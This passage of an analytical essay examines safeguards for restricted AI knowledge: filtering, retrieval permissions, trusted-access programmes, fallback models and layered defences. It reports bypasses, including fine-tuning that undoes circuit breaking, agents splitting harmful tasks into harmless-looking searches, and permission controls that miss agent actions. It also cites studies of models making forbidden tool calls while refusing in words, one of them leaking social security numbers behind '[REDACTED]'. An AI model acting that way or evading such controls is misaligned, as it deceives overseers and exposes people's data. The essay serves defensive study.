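The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. Experts were meant to know the answers, other people to find the questions hard, and anyone with the abstract to find them trivial. Each model took the test without the abstracts and again with the relevant abstract in its prompt.

The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them. (O'Brien and colleagues plot the scores without printing exact values.) Filtering had removed facts about biology but not the ability to read, which was all the models needed when they had the abstracts.

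Circuit breaking, another defence in the study, did stop the models from using the abstracts. Filtered models with circuit breaking often failed to give the right answer even when the abstract contained it. The method trains a model to keep its usual internal states on harmless examples but produce states at right angles to them on harmful ones, which scrambles the information that later layers use. This happens whether the harmful material comes from the model's memory or from a page.

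However, a little further training on harmless Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the kind of text that had been removed and also supplied the abstracts, all the defences failed, whether used alone or together.

That combined attack requires fine-tuning the model, which a developer that keeps the weights private can refuse or supervise, whereas retrieval requires only a search tool. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same study, likens the test with abstracts to a search tool that always finds the right page. Real searches are less reliable, but the models in the study were small and had not been trained as assistants. A frontier model would presumably be much better at finding and using what it needs, so a developer that filters its training data also has to decide what the model may look up.

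### Blocked sites and screened pages

The simplest restriction is a list of websites that the search tool may not open. It is easy to set up and predictable, and it works well against a known source, such as a database of restricted procedures. But other sites may repeat the same facts, and search results may include excerpts from blocked pages. For example, the navigation company could block its own code list but overlook an old invoice that contains some of the same information.

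The company could instead allow only approved sources. This suits an assistant with a narrow job, such as answering questions from a hospital's drug handbook, but would make a general chatbot much less useful. Approved sources can also supply pieces of the restricted knowledge. If the assistant already has a few distances from City 50337, an ordinary atlas contains the rest of the information needed to identify the city.

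A classifier can also screen each page after the search tool fetches it and before the model reads it. This can catch restricted material on a site that nobody thought to block. *SafeSearch* (2025) suggests that fetched text is worth screening. The safest model in its comparison gave harmful responses to 1.9% of the requests in a public test set when it worked alone, and to 11.2% when it worked as a search agent. Systems that always added search results to the prompt were typically more harmful than agents that could choose not to search.

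A classifier that screens one page at a time can let through ten individually harmless pages that together contain a restricted procedure. It could check all ten together, but this takes more compute, and it would have to find a few relevant sentences in a long text.

### Documents that the user may not open

Most assistants that answer from a company's files use *retrieval-augmented generation*, which searches the files for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. The assistant's account can often open far more files than the user can, so if the search runs with the assistant's permissions, the user may learn what is in files they can't open. Security researchers call such an assistant a *confused deputy*. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, cites a demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot exposed the contents of a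 supposedly deleted confidential document.

The most dependable restriction for confidential records is to check the user's permissions, not the assistant's, before any passage reaches the model. It is dependable because it doesn't have to recognise what is sensitive, as a filter does, and because a jailbreak can't extract a passage that was never in the prompt.

Permission checks have to cover everyone who will see the result. For example, a manager who asks an assistant to draft an email to her team can read all their performance reviews, but team members can't read each other's. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that answers use only material that every intended recipient has permission to see. The same rule limits training on private documents. A model fine-tuned on all of a company's restricted files could safely serve only people allowed to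 read every file, and the company may have no one with that access.

Permissions can also be wrong or out of date. An employee may leave a project partway through a long task, after the assistant has read the project's files. An assistant that follows links from one record to the next needs permissions checked again at each step, as some systems in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) do. According to the survey, protections for retrieval commonly make the system slower, less useful or worse at finding documents.

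A user can sometimes learn that a file exists without ever reading it. If a hospital's assistant answers questions about a patient differently when the cancer clinic holds a file on him, the difference reveals something about his health. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) describes a defence that adds random noise to each document's relevance score before the system selects the best matches. The noise makes any one document's effect on the answer less predictable, but the system will sometimes select a worse match.

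### Fewer tools and no network

Some restricted results depend more on specialised software than on documents. A developer can leave such software, for example a program for designing proteins, out of its public assistant, which removes a capability that the model may not have by itself. But an assistant that can write and run code may be able to build a simple replacement. For City 50337, the specialised tool is a few lines of geometry code. A user may also run the original program elsewhere and paste in the results.

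Network isolation means running the assistant's code on a machine that can't reach the internet, or that can reach only approved addresses. It prevents outside lookups and makes it harder to send confidential files out, but it doesn't restrict access to documents already on the machine. An approved connection can also be used for any purpose. Yang (2026) points out in *AgentTrust* that an agent which sends out a customer database over an allowed web connection has stayed within its sandbox.

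Yang instead proposes inspecting the meaning of each action before it runs and looking for known dangerous sequences, such as reading a password file, encoding it and sending it away. In Yang's own tests, the system gave the correct verdict in 95% of 300 scenarios. Nobody else has reported testing it on those scenarios, and its seven stored sequences don't include drawing conclusions from harmless files. Isolation can also fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that agents in a cybersecurity test compromised another company's systems in 2026, after which OpenAI paused some training to strengthen its isolation and network controls.

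### Could the user not search without the model?

One objection to these restrictions is that they achieve little when the user could find the restricted fact with a single search, without an assistant. O'Brien and colleagues say this of their own experiment. They expect a model to add little in such cases because a person could use the same search tool. Their questions support this, since the answers were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract.

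Besides fetching pages, a good assistant decides what to search for, discards irrelevant or wrong results, combines the rest and explains it at the user's level. Someone who can't tell which of 1,000 abstracts matters gets a lot of help from a model that can. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes an experiment by another researcher, Li, in which agents with web search linked anonymised interviews to the people who had given them. The agents split the task into searches that each looked harmless, and the safeguards let them through. A patient investigator could have run the same searches, but an agent can do it for every interview in a collection.

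The objection is strong for facts stated plainly on a public page, and a developer that blocks such pages mostly annoys people. It is weaker for knowledge that takes an expert days to assemble from many sources. It fails for confidential records, because an outsider can search a hospital's files only through the hospital's assistant. For restricted science, a model's ability to use documents can also help the developer, which can leave the subject out of training and attach a library on it only for vetted users.

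### Two salary totals

Permission checks can fail even when configured correctly, because a user may be allowed to see every source but not to know what the sources reveal together. Database researchers call this the *inference problem*, which long predates language models.

Suppose that a company keeps individual salaries secret but lets managers see totals for any group of at least ten people. A manager asks for the total for the twelve people in the sales team and gets £624,000. She then asks for the total for the eleven who work in the London office and gets £571,000. The twelfth person works in Leeds, and so that person earns

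£624,000 − £571,000 = £53,000

Both answers complied with the rule. Raising the minimum group size to 100 would not help, because she could still compare a group of 101 with a group of 100.

The company could round each total to the nearest £10,000. The manager would then see £620,000 and £570,000, a difference of £50,000. Each total may be off by up to £5,000, so she would know only that the salary is between £40,000 and £60,000. But she can ask for other totals that include the same person, and each one may narrow the range. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim described how to reconstruct much of a private database from many such inexact answers, unless the errors are large. Adding fresh random noise to each answer has a similar weakness, because she could ask for the same total a hundred times and average the answers, which reduces the typical error to a tenth.

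The company could also record which totals it has given out and refuse any that differs from an earlier one by a single person. Two managers could still each request one total and compare them, which is the same problem as unlinked accounts.

An AI assistant makes this worse because it reads many files and can subtract one total from another without being asked. A manager might ask why payroll costs rose in April. The assistant reads the totals for March and April, finds a note welcoming one new colleague, and explains the rise by giving that colleague's salary, which the manager may not have wanted to know. She had permission to open all three files, so a check on each file would have found nothing wrong.

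The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of files. An assistant with access to 1,000 files needs 1,000 permission checks, but those files form 499,500 pairs, which is too many to write a rule for each, even without counting larger groups.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, distinguishes two versions of the problem. In *inference*, a single response lets someone deduce a fact they never saw. In *composition*, they can deduce the fact only by combining two or more responses. The payroll explanation goes further than either, because the assistant itself deduces the fact and states it. An output filter might catch this if the company gives it the salaries to compare with the answer. It is less likely to catch an answer that says only that the new colleague "accounts for most of the increase".

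Standard access control doesn't address the reconstruction of restricted knowledge from permitted sources because it attaches permissions to people and files. Tallam traces this approach to models from the 1970s, such as Bell and LaPadula's, which stops people from reading documents above their clearance and stops secrets from flowing into less secret documents. Labels that follow information from its sources into the answer don't solve the problem either, because if every source is labelled "permitted", so is the answer. Tallam argues that a system must also check whether the user may see the combined result, and reports that several new designs control how agents pass on permissions but that none yet provides a complete solution.

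There is some evidence that this happens in realistic settings. Tallam cites an experiment in which a planner divided legitimate-looking requests into harmless subtasks that together broke a company's security policy. This worked in 71% of 14 business scenarios, a small set. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) examines several agents that each hold part of a person's data. No single agent reveals the sensitive fact, but someone who questions all of them can work it out. One defence, in which each agent tries to infer the questioner's intent before answering, reduced leakage but made the agents noticeably less helpful to honest users. A second, in which the agents consult each other before answering, balanced privacy and helpfulness better.

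Trace monitoring is only of limited help in the salary case, because a capable model may be able to do one subtraction without writing it down. The company would probably do better to limit which files the assistant can use together in one task. For example, an assistant that explains payroll totals could work without access to the staff newsletter.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether models trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse to look up restricted material. It covered six leading models of early 2026. Each model worked as an assistant in a regulated field, such as pharmaceuticals or law, and had a few simulated tools that returned invented personal data. The researchers asked for data that the assistant was not supposed to access, usually with a jailbreak. They used fixed rules to score the tool calls separately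 from the final text.

The researchers also varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation. One version was neutral, one told the model to check that each action was authorised, and one encouraged it to use its tools freely. The table shows the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call.

| Model | Neutral instructions | Extra safety instructions | Encouragement to use tools |
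| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Models sometimes refused a request in their final text after already making a forbidden tool call. Even with the extra safety instructions, this happened in 219 runs, and all six models did it at least once. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals came with a forbidden call.

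Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound, because the researchers generally counted any call to a tool described as accessing sensitive data as forbidden, even if the model might then have decided not to use the data. In the 219 runs, the final text contained none of the invented personal data. But the data had still reached the model, which could pass them on by another route. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its text while putting the unredacted social security numbers into a tool call, which a filter that checked only the answer would have missed.

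Claude's lead comes mostly from using tools less. Under neutral instructions, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs, and runs without tool calls automatically count as safe. When they did use tools, all six models stayed within the rules in only 11% to 24% of runs. This supports removing tools an assistant doesn't need, since it may judge poorly when to use them.

Cartagena and Teixeira then added software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the results. Under neutral instructions, this reduced the share of runs in which personal data reached the answer by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the test could have missed a change of less than roughly 10 points. Because the attempts continue, the blocking has to work every time. The software's rules also flagged 3.8% of runs with legitimate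 requests.

Some traces contained clear warnings that a monitor could use. In 222 of the 254 unsafe Claude runs that the researchers classified, Claude acknowledged the risk in its reasoning before going ahead. In another run, it recognised a jailbreak and resolved not to go along with it, but then tried to read four sets of production credentials anyway, reasoning that the access controls would stop anything improper. DeepSeek more often complied without any sign of concern. The researchers categorised the runs with an automatic keyword search, so the counts are approximate, and newer models may behave differently.

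### Actions that no control checks

A layer that blocks forbidden actions can only check actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. For example, an agent may send a request to an outside tool, but its software may also open a file directly or start a program that keeps running after the tool call has finished. The paper also identifies which paths a control can check from each of several positions. The table shows four of these positions and leaves out paths that depend on how a company sets up its system.

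| Position of the control | Paths checked, out of 15 | What the control can inspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A gateway for tool calls sent over the web | 1 | The full content of each call |
| A gateway for all calls to tool servers, with other network connections blocked | 3, and direct connections prevented | The full content of each call |
| The software that runs the agent | 5 | The tool, its inputs and the session |
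| The operating system's kernel | 13 | File paths and network addresses, but not the tool or session |

Programs must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a connection. A control placed there could check more paths than one placed anywhere else, but it would have the least information about them. For example, it might record that the assistant opened a patient's file but not which doctor had asked. Five of the 15 paths bypass every control position outside the kernel. One of these is the agent's software opening files directly, which is an obvious way to reach confidential documents.

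Toyoda and colleagues tested the analysis by replaying 15 fixed actions, without a language model, and comparing each control's records with a separate record from the kernel. The results for these actions matched their predictions. The kernel's record confirmed that blocking direct network connections worked. But the one kernel-level control they tested checked only seven of the 15 actions. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message because its developers had not connected it to the relevant parts of the system. The actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table is based on analysis rather than testing.

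A permission system can misjudge the actions it checks and fail to check others. Tallam cites an evaluation of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, using cases that left the user's authorisation deliberately unclear. The system missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the system's classifier, because the agent made them by editing files. Before giving the assistant real documents, a company that relies on such a control should at least test it with an action the control must refuse. Toyoda and colleagues did this before every run, since a control that has started may not yet be working.

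### What a query log adds to the trace

A *query log* records the searches an assistant sends and the files and tools it requests. It covers a weakness of trace monitoring, which is that a model can leave a reason out of its trace. The model has to send a request to fetch a page, so if its requests pass through the control that keeps the log, the log will record them even when the trace doesn't mention them.

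A model's search queries can be much less safe than the answers that follow. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) scored the two separately for models trained to search. For two larger models, the best safety scores were 92.5 and 97.8 for answers, but 22.8 and 51.0 for queries. Some models sent harmful queries immediately after a refusal, although in that test the researchers had written the refusal and opened a search for the model to complete.

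The log doesn't record why the assistant made a request. If a hospital's assistant opens nine patients' files in a minute, it may be preparing a ward round or trying to work out which patient matches a description. The trace may show which. In the salary example, the log would show three ordinary files and no subtraction, while the trace might contain the subtraction or only its result. A monitor therefore needs both records and must read several queries together.

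An assistant that works on private documents and searches the public web sends some of its queries to another company. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) reports that research agents built on six open models often revealed private business information this way. No single query had to contain the secret, because someone who watched the queries over time could piece it together. Training the agents only to do better research increased the leakage. Training that also penalised the queries that added to the leak made the agents more private and better at research. A company that can't retrain its assistant could check outgoing queries against its confidential files, or let the assistant search the web only in tasks that don't involve those files.

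## Who gets access to the restricted knowledge?

Two people ask an assistant to prove that a flaw in a hospital's booking software can let an intruder in. One works for the hospital and needs the proof before anyone will pay for a repair. The other wants the patients' records. Their requests may be identical, along with the model's reasoning, searches and answer. A safeguard that examines only those would then have to treat both people alike.

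Biology has the same problem. For example, OpenAI's misuse monitor restricts help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, which some vaccine researchers do as part of their job. Anthropic describes much advanced use of its models as *dual use*, meaning that the same query can be beneficial from a biologist and dangerous from someone else. The developer can refuse everyone, help everyone or try to find out who is asking.

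An invented example shows what a developer can gain by vetting applicants. Suppose that 10,000 people apply to a trusted access programme for help with a sensitive task, and ten of them mean harm. If the programme admits 60% of the honest applicants and 5% of the dishonest ones, it will serve 5,994 honest people and, on average, half a dishonest one. The share of dishonest users falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 12,000 without the developer getting any better at judging requests, but the programme also turns away 3,996 honest people.

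### Checking who is asking

Some researchers want companies that rent out computing power for AI to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that this is much easier when customers are training a model than when they are using one. A customer who books a large cluster of chips for a long training run is easy to identify. Requests to a finished model are small and arrive in enormous numbers, often from other programs. Checking them also intrudes more on privacy, because they contain what people asked.

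Developers concentrate their checks on the few users who want more than the standard service. An institutional check can confirm that a laboratory exists, does the kind of research it claims to do and has someone responsible for its staff. An identity check on one person establishes less, because it can show that an applicant is who she says she is but not what she plans to do.

OpenAI runs a separate programme for each of its two restricted subjects. Trusted Access for Biology Research is for organisations. OpenAI verifies the institution and reviews its intended use of the model, then permits some higher-risk answers that its filters would otherwise block. Members use the same mainline models as everyone else.

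The cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, also accepts individuals who verify their identity. OpenAI planned to open access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity work in stages, first to a small group of testers and then more widely through a level called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that defenders would at first meet more friction than it intends in the long run.

### What Daybreak Blue unlocks

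A security team that finds a flaw often needs a *proof-of-concept exploit*, a demonstration that someone could use the flaw to break in. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test requests for these exploits under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On red-teaming tasks, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws.

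Those increases are so large that the account's status matters far more than the wording of a request. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost the same pattern, with exploit demonstrations rising from 5% to 90%. The figures also mean that the standard model will hardly ever help a defender outside the programme prove that a flaw is real.

Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the tasks in a separate evaluation of what OpenAI calls arbitrary cyber requests. OpenAI takes this as evidence that the programme stays within its intended scope. The evidence is fairly good, although a partly completed request can still help a skilled attacker, and the 3.5% and the 92% come from different sets of tasks. Both programmes still block the most dangerous kinds of help for all users.

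### Stricter settings for risky accounts

OpenAI applies a stricter setting to risky accounts, which moves Astra's *refusal boundary*, the line between requests the model answers and requests it declines, toward declining more requests. In cybersecurity, Astra then refuses most of the dual-use work that the standard setting allows. The monitors also read more context for these accounts. Under the stricter setting for biology, Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 for responding safely. This score measures how well the model keeps to the stricter boundary, but it doesn't measure how many toxicologists are refused answers they need.

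OpenAI can send an account that exceeds its risk thresholds to a more thorough automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then watch the account more closely, restrict it, suspend it or invite its owner to apply for trusted access. The invitation is sensible because an account full of questions about toxins may belong to a specialist the programme is meant for. If the owner is an attacker, however, they may be able to return to the standard setting by opening a new account, unless OpenAI can link it to the old one.

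Outside evaluators sometimes get a version with fewer restrictions than any of these. SecureBio tested a copy of Astra without its biology refusals, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Such copies help measure danger, but a developer has to limit access to a handful of people.

### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic released its first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic said wider access would depend on better safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took 31 minutes in recent testing to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

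In June Anthropic released a new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had extra safeguards on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, for a small number of partners. Anthropic lifts safeguards by subject. The Glasswing partners got a model without the cybersecurity safeguards. For biology, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Biologists seldom need exploits, and keeping those safeguards limits the damage if a vetted user turns out to be dishonest or careless.

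For everyone else, Anthropic uses a *fallback model*. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about a restricted subject, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data. A student whose harmless question triggers a classifier still gets a competent answer, which makes it easier for Anthropic to set the classifiers cautiously. At launch, it set them so cautiously that most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8.

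Falling back to a weaker model protects restricted knowledge only if that model can't supply it. This can work when deriving a procedure takes a long chain of difficult reasoning, because the weaker model may fail to complete it. But if the navigation company trained both its models on the same distances, the fallback wouldn't protect the identity of City 50337, since even GPT-3.5 could name Paris. The fallback model therefore needs its own filters and its own test for leftover knowledge.

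Anthropic has since narrowed the restrictions. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing, mainly to help with everyday matters such as understanding symptoms and lab results. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that any user may now ask the next version of the model to find flaws in software, but not to develop exploits for them. Together with other changes, this reduced false alarms in cybersecurity by 60%. Many of the users the first version sent to a weaker model evidently needed no vetting.

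### Telling the user

Zvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the models' safety report, that Anthropic first planned to limit Fable 5's help in one area, developing frontier AI models, without telling the user. The system would have altered the user's prompt or steered the model's internal states to make its help less effective, instead of switching to Opus 4.8. Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours after a strong public reaction, and the fallback is now always visible.

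Visible fallbacks seem clearly better than hidden ones for a public service. A hidden fallback would waste an honest researcher's time, and she would have no reason to appeal or apply for trusted access because she wouldn't know that anything had happened. In medicine or laboratory work, a deliberately weakened answer that looks complete could also hurt someone. Hidden fallbacks do have an advantage against attackers. An attacker who sees a fallback knows that a classifier has fired and can rephrase the request, while a hidden one might waste weeks of his time. But a developer can deal with repeated attempts by watching the account.

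### Why Anthropic switched Fable 5 off

Three days after the launch, on 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

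The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement at the time, reproduced by the blogger Willison (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations.

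Anthropic maintains that the bypass exposed nothing unique to Mythos-class models. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. If it is right, the bypass exposed only knowledge that was already available elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

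The episode shows that a system can separate users only by facts the developer has already collected and verified, a limit that better filters would do little to remove. Anthropic knew which organisations were in Glasswing, but the government asked about nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers and their customers now need to consider controls for evaluating users' nationality. Checking everyone's passport in advance would avoid another sudden shutdown, but it would create a large store of sensitive documents for a rule that may never be introduced.

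### Keeping the knowledge in a separate library

Refusal boundaries and filters leave the knowledge inside the model that everyone uses, so a jailbreak may still get it out. A developer can instead leave the subject out of training and keep the relevant documents in a library that only vetted users' assistants can search. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with biology abstracts suggests this could work, since their models trained on filtered data could use the documents they were given.

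A library has practical advantages over a looser filter. The developer can withdraw access the moment someone leaves a project, and can give a virologist access to one section without opening the rest. The library also logs which documents the assistant fetches. Someone who jailbreaks the public model gets nothing from the library, because the public model can't reach it.

A library might still disappoint its users, because research is harder than answering a multiple-choice question with the right abstract at hand. A researcher has to know which of a thousand papers matter and needs background understanding that no single document supplies. A model that never learned the subject may lack both. Vetted users can also copy the documents, and the developer can't take the copies back.

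### Knowledge with a switch

A more ambitious approach keeps the knowledge inside the model, but in a part that the developer can turn off. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues tested alongside filtering, suits this approach. They trained it as small sets of additional weights, called *adapters*, at six layers of the network, and left the rest of the model unchanged. In principle, a provider could run the model with the adapters for the public and without them for vetted users.

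The adapters also hindered the use of supplied documents, which filtering alone doesn't do. Further training easily undid them, which is a serious problem for a model that anyone can download and retrain. This matters much less for a model behind an API, where the provider controls both the weights and whether the adapters are on. However, O'Brien and colleagues were testing a lasting protection for downloadable models, not a way to serve two groups of users, so their results don't show how well the model would work for the vetted group.

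Adapters don't remove the knowledge, however, so a jailbreak may still reach it by a path they don't cover. *Gradient routing* is meant to confine the knowledge to one part of the network. During training, text on the chosen subject changes only that part. The developer can then delete it from the public version and keep it in the version for vetted users. If the separation is clean, one training run produces both versions.

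It is hard to show that the separation is clean. As with unlearning, a low score on questions about the subject isn't enough. A better test is to retrain the public version on the deleted subject and see how quickly the knowledge returns. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training, more than ten times as much as existing methods applied after training. A switchable model should come close to that with the switch off. It should also undergo the unknown-city test, because documents that nobody thought to route may contain hints about a restricted subject.

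### When a trusted account goes wrong

Someone who steals a vetted user's login gets all the access that vetting was supposed to deny them. OpenAI's threat analysis includes compromised trusted identities, and the company requires individual members to turn on its Advanced Account Security before they can get Daybreak Blue. Those who don't stay at the standard level. Stronger login security prevents many thefts, but it doesn't stop someone who takes over a computer after its owner has logged in. The thief is still limited by the blocks that apply to vetted users, and by the safeguards that stay in place when access is widened in only one subject.

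An insider is harder to stop because their credentials are real. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He would have passed a check on his institution. A developer can reduce the risk by giving each researcher a separate account and making the institution responsible for who holds one. If a laboratory shared one login, the developer would not know whom to ask about a suspicious request.

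People may also end up using approved access for purposes they hadn't planned when they applied. A tester hired to examine the hospital's booking system may get curious about the laboratory that shares its network. Such drift is easier to notice when each approval specifies particular systems, projects and end dates. But this makes more work for everyone, because members have to ask permission again when their projects change. A developer will be tempted to approve broad purposes like "security research", which cover almost any request.

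These measures, like other runtime safeguards, don't apply to models that people run on their own machines. O'Brien and colleagues note that open-weight models tend to trail closed ones by only six to twelve months, and that nobody can recall the copies once the weights are released. Ansari adds that controls on a hosting platform can still work after fine-tuning removes a model's built-in protections, but someone using their own hardware doesn't need a platform. If a comparable open model exists, refusing an unvetted user achieves little, because they can use the open model instead.

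Supporters of trusted access can reply that a delay of several months is worth having. This is a good reply in cybersecurity, where a defender who gets a strong model first can find and repair a flaw before open models catch up. It is weaker in biology, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in six months. The better response there is to filter the training data of open models, an approach O'Brien and colleagues set out to test.

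### Does vetting favour large institutions?

A self-employed security researcher or a small clinic in a country that the developer considers risky lacks a university hospital's legal department, biosafety committee and recognised name. OpenAI admits only organisations to its biology programme and is restricting cybersecurity access in high-risk jurisdictions. Anthropic chose a small group as its first Glasswing partners. People without access may need the help more, since a large company that can't use the model can still hire specialists.

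Developers need some initial criterion for access, and an institution gives them more to verify and someone to hold responsible. These are the usual reasons for favouring institutions, but they justify less exclusion than they appear to. In the invented programme above, 40% of honest applicants failed the check. If most of them were independent researchers, the check tested paperwork more than intentions. A well-funded attacker can set up a company with a convincing website. An institution's size is weak evidence of good intentions, and the insider problem grows with the number of employees.

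Allowing individuals to apply, as OpenAI does for cybersecurity, answers part of the objection. A developer could also let a professional body or university vouch for people without an institution. It could publish its criteria and give reasons when it rejects someone. Publishing how many applicants of each kind it accepts would help too, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether its decisions reflect caution or favouritism.

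Narrowing the restrictions probably helps more people than any improvement to the application form. When Anthropic reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, students with ordinary questions benefited without having to prove anything about themselves. Narrower restrictions also make vetting less unfair, because fewer people need it. Some unfairness will remain, because any check strict enough to stop dishonest applicants will also stop some honest ones who can't document who they are.

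### Watching the people who passed

Vetting assesses a person before they use the system, so it can't show what they do afterwards or whether the person typing is still the one who was vetted. OpenAI's programmes therefore keep monitoring vetted users and can act against their accounts. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from the trusted partners using Mythos 5, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It says it doesn't train models on this data and logs every time an employee looks at it.

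A monitor needs different instructions for vetted users. A reasoning trace about exploiting a flaw is a warning sign in most accounts but routine in a security tester's. If the monitor flagged every such trace, it would raise alarms constantly and reviewers would soon ignore them. It should instead flag traces that don't match the approved purpose. For example, if a hospital's tester has permission to attack the booking system, the monitor should flag a trace that discusses how to enter the laboratory system. This works only if the developer records the scope of the approval in a form that the monitor can use.

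An agent with looser filters can do more harm if it exceeds its instructions, even when the user is honest. This is another reason to keep monitoring sessions after a user has passed an identity check. OpenAI's misalignment monitor addresses this danger.

Business customers often dislike having another company store their conversations, and a hospital or a defence contractor may have legal reasons to forbid it. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic is preparing a system that keeps the records in cloud storage entirely under the customer's control. Until that is ready, eligible customers can have Anthropic retain no records. Anthropic says the new system will match the best available protection against misuse. Customer-controlled storage protects the customer's privacy, but if developers extend it to vetted institutions, the evidence against a dishonest employee may be in storage that his employer controls.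 The developer would then need some assurance that the employee can't delete it.

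## Do the layers fail together?

No safeguard described so far is dependable enough to use alone, so developers run several at once and hope that one catches what another misses. Engineers call this *defence in depth*. A nuclear plant, for example, has surveillance systems and emergency plans in case its normal controls fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates the idea with psychologist James Reason's model of stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident normally happens only where the holes line up.

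### How much three layers can miss

Suppose that trace monitoring misses 20% of harmful cases, an output filter misses 10% and access control misses 5%. These rates are invented for illustration. If the three fail independently and any one of them can block a case, together they miss

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.001

or 0.1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this multiplication as the claim behind layering and complains that people recommend layers without working out what each one is worth.

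Independence is a demanding condition. The output filter has to miss only 10% of the cases that the trace monitor has already missed, and those may be the difficult ones. At worst, every case that gets past access control also gets past the other two layers. The stack then misses 5%, fifty times as much as the multiplication predicts. For n layers with miss rates m₁ to mₙ, the joint miss rate J always lies within these bounds:

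max(0, m₁ + … + mₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ J ≤ min(m₁, …, mₙ)

The upper bound on the stack's miss rate is the best layer's miss rate, because the stack catches everything that layer catches. The lower bound is zero in the example, since the layers might together catch every case. It rises above zero only when the layers are poor. For instance, if two layers each miss 60% of cases, at least 20% of cases must get past both.

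For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact value between those bounds:

J = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. For the trace monitor and the output filter above, the formula gives 0.02 + 0.12ρ. A correlation of 0.3 raises their joint miss rate to 5.6%, from the 2% obtained by multiplying the two rates. This is still lower than the 10% miss rate of the filter alone.

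The assumption that layers fail independently matters more as layers are added. Dung and Mai consider ten layers that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

### Why the same cases slip through

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. A newer study found the same pattern in code written by twelve language models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much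 as it would have if their errors had been independent.

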